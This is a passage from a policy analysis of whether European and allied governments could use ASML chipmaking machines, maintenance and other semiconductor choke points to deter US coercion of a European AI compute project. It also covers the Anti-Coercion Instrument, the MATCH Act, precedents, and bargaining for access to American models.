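| Month 1 | Washington offers exemptions to some members and threatens others with tariffs; TSMC and Nvidia stock up | Governments write licence rules; the project is missing 125,000 chips |
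| Month 3 | Nvidia's output falls if maintenance or South Korean memory has stopped | The project is missing 375,000 chips, and some finished data centres stand empty |
| Month 6 | Missing EUV machines have had almost no effect | The project is missing 750,000 chips |
| Months 9–12 | TSMC's expansion begins to slow | The project is missing 1.1 to 1.5 million chips |

If the coalition withheld only EUV machines, the project would be missing more than a third of its chips before Nvidia lost any output. Advance warning would help the American side further. The Netherlands and Japan announced controls on chipmaking machines for China in March 2023 but did not enforce them until that summer and autumn. China's imports of such machines in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

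Nvidia's investors, however, would react before production slowed. The company's share price depends on expected growth, so a believable threat to TSMC's expansion could lower it on the first day. The threat's deterrent effect therefore depends less on how quickly chipmaking machines run short than on whether Americans believe allied governments would carry it out.

### What the law allows

Allied governments can restrict exports of chipmaking machines. CSIS explains that Article 9 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods lets a member state control exports of unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Japan used a 1949 law on foreign trade for similar controls, and South Korea and Taiwan can also add goods to their national control lists. These powers would be harder to justify using in a trade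 dispute with an ally. The Dutch government, for example, would have to explain how a sale to TSMC threatened public security.

Maintenance is harder to restrict. The allies in CSIS's survey control services only when those services relate to weapons of mass destruction, so the allies might be able to block spare parts but not the work of engineers.

Allies' export controls also rarely cover goods made abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule.

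Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so the Dutch would have to stop supplying chipmaking machines to Taiwanese factories to put pressure on Washington. If they stopped only shipments to the United States, they would hurt Intel, Micron and TSMC's plant in Arizona but leave most of Nvidia's production unaffected.

Taiwan could reduce Nvidia's output faster than any other government by holding back TSMC's finished chips. It is very unlikely to do so, because it relies on American support against China and TSMC earns a great deal from Nvidia. Leicht would welcome Taiwan but says that including it is "really stretching the limits" of realism. Taiwan would probably side with Washington during a Dutch halt.

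### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a law for disputes of this kind, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to change a decision that belongs to the EU or a member state. The European Commission examines the case, and the Council, which represents the member states, decides whether it amounts to coercion. The Commission then tries to negotiate, with countermeasures as a last resort.

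According to the European Parliament, those countermeasures can include restrictions on exports of goods, and the Associated Press (2026) lists services as well. The EU might therefore be able to stop ASML's maintenance work where national law could not. But the instrument is meant to target the coercing country, so it is unclear whether the EU could use it to stop shipments to Taiwan.

The US government could also argue that it refused the chips for security reasons and not to coerce Europe. That argument would be much weaker if American officials offered to resume deliveries once Europe abandoned the project.

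The German think tank SWP (2026) estimated that the process would take four to six months to reach countermeasures, though governments could speed it up if they agreed. After four to six months, the project would be missing 500,000 to 750,000 chips.

Getting agreement may be harder. The Council needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 members, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* examined 27 episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016 and found that none affected more than seven of them. The European Future AI Initiative also has seven founding countries. If only those seven lost their chips, at least eight others would have to vote for a confrontation with Washington over a project they had not joined. Leicht's design would include the whole EU, so every government would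 have a stake in the vote.

President Trump's threats over Greenland in January 2026 concerned a member state's territory, which is a more serious matter than chips. DW reported that Macron wanted to use the instrument but Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, hesitated, and the Associated Press found most member states sceptical. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) concludes that the EU has the powers it needs against coercion but lacks the political will to use them. The Observatory proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and that governments vote only on the response.

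### Washington's hold over ASML

ASML's machines contain a great deal of American technology. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes the light source, and another subsidiary in San Jose makes tools for finding defects. ASML also builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Since December 2024, American rules have covered foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chips, which according to CSIS is practically all of it.

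These rules let Washington block ASML's sales but not force ASML to sell, so they would not directly defeat a Dutch halt. Washington could retaliate by blocking shipments of Cymer's light sources to the Netherlands. ASML could then build no EUV machines, which would badly damage the Dutch economy but also worsen TSMC's shortage.

American parts would be more useful against a halt in maintenance. Washington could press Cymer to supply factories in Taiwan directly, which could keep some machines running longer, though nobody could replace Zeiss's mirrors. The rules would also make it hard for the coalition to threaten to sell advanced equipment to China, an extreme step that Leicht mentions.

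The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would extend this control. It would ban the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines to Chinese chipmakers and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, Washington would have to apply its own controls to any machine with even one American component (Casteels, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, 2026). *The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes how China makes near-frontier chips on older ASML machines, a practice the bill's supporters want to stop.

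In early December 2026, Congress was trying to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill before its holiday break, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The same report cites a JPMorgan estimate that the restrictions could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

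Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed Dutch opposition to the bill, and that EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". That is more support than the Dutch had in 2023. But the public response has been limited to lobbying and protest, with no threat to withhold machines, even though the bill directly threatens ASML's business. If the bill passes, ASML will depend more on TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the customers that the coercion shield might require it to cut off.

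### Has this kind of pressure worked before?

The closest test of ASML's value as leverage is the American campaign from 2022 to 2024 to restrict its sales to China. Dylan asked former American officials why they had not used the foreign direct product rule against the Dutch sooner. They mostly mentioned the value of alliances, and some worried that foreign companies would stop using American parts. None mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation, and several wished they had pushed harder.

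IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that Washington put pressure on the Dutch, even bringing its support for Ukraine into the talks, and that the largest EU states gave the Dutch little help because they cared more about their own car industries.

The case shows that owning a choke point is not enough to make Washington cautious. It is weaker evidence about the coercion shield, because the Netherlands acted alone and made no explicit threat. The officials also served under President Biden, who valued alliances for their own sake. A government that cares less about allies might push harder, but it might also take a threat against Nvidia more seriously.

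China has been more successful. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms, and China responded by restricting exports of rare earths. After the two presidents met in October, both sides suspended their measures for a year, as Calcara and Meyers recount. That autumn China also blocked exports of cheap chips made by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company whose assets the Dutch government had frozen. European carmakers panicked and the Dutch suspended their intervention, according to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026).

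Factories use up rare earths and car chips constantly, so a shortage appears within weeks. Memory and photoresist are the allied inputs most like them, and both come mainly from countries that Leicht does not expect to join. China also does not rely on the United States for its defence.

Bruegel thinks a strong position in chipmaking can give Europe "a credible retaliation threat". Dylan sets three conditions for such a threat: the leading power must be unable to replace the input, it must lose more from a cut-off than the country imposing it, and that country must be able to withstand escalation. Leicht's initial coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia meets the first condition as long as ASML has no competitor in EUV. It would struggle to meet the second, at least in the first year, and would find the third hardest.

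### Who would break ranks?

The Netherlands is the most exposed member of that coalition, and the shield would fail without it. ASML would lose sales and could lose access to its American parts. At roughly $250 million a machine, a year without EUV deliveries would cost it about $17.5 billion. The project could afford to compensate ASML, since that is 3.5% of a $500 billion budget, but money would not repair ASML's relations with the handful of customers it works closely with to improve its machines. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj compares using a choke point to a bee sting, because a country that uses one may lose it.

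The large upfront contributions in Leicht's design would make leaving expensive, but the Dutch government would still decide on its own export licences. Washington could offer the Dutch a generous exemption from the MATCH Act, plus all the chips their companies wanted, in return for allowing ASML's machines to be exported. A treaty that moved the licensing decision to the coalition would make such a deal harder. Bruegel sees a similar advantage in EU-level export controls, which would spread foreign pressure across all members, but governments are reluctant to give up this power, and most of the intelligence needed to run such controls is held nationally.

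Germany would face a smaller version of the Dutch problem. It could stop exports of Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers, but higher American tariffs on its cars could cost it more than the project was worth. Poland and the Baltic states supply nothing essential to Nvidia, and they depend so heavily on American forces and intelligence against Russia that they might vote against using the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so it would be an easy target for tariffs.

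South Korea and Japan would be even more exposed if they joined, because American troops help defend both. But they would also add the inputs whose loss would affect Nvidia soonest, so the countries that could make the shield work quickly have the strongest reasons to stay out of it.

### Bargaining for access instead

Leicht and many who doubt that allies could win a direct confrontation would rather use the same leverage to secure access to American models. In seeking that access, allies can offer help with export controls as well as make threats. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot slow China much without the countries that make memory and chipmaking equipment, and that it should offset the uneven costs its controls impose on them.

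The Netherlands could, for example, agree to stop servicing ASML's older machines in China if Washington promised that Europeans could buy any AI model on general sale in the United States. Washington has wanted such help for years, and it would lose far less by making that promise than by equipping a rival to American labs. Calcara and Meyers suggest a broader, long-term version in which a club of democracies would share the costs of security measures and give up one-sided bargaining, though they consider it unrealistic for now.

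Allies could win a promise of access more easily than a guaranteed supply of 3 million chips, but Washington could also break the promise more easily, since it cannot switch off chips it has already exported. A government that regards American promises as worthless would still prefer the chips. The Dutch may also have little time to trade cooperation on China for either, because if Congress passes the MATCH Act, Washington will be able to impose most of what they could have offered.
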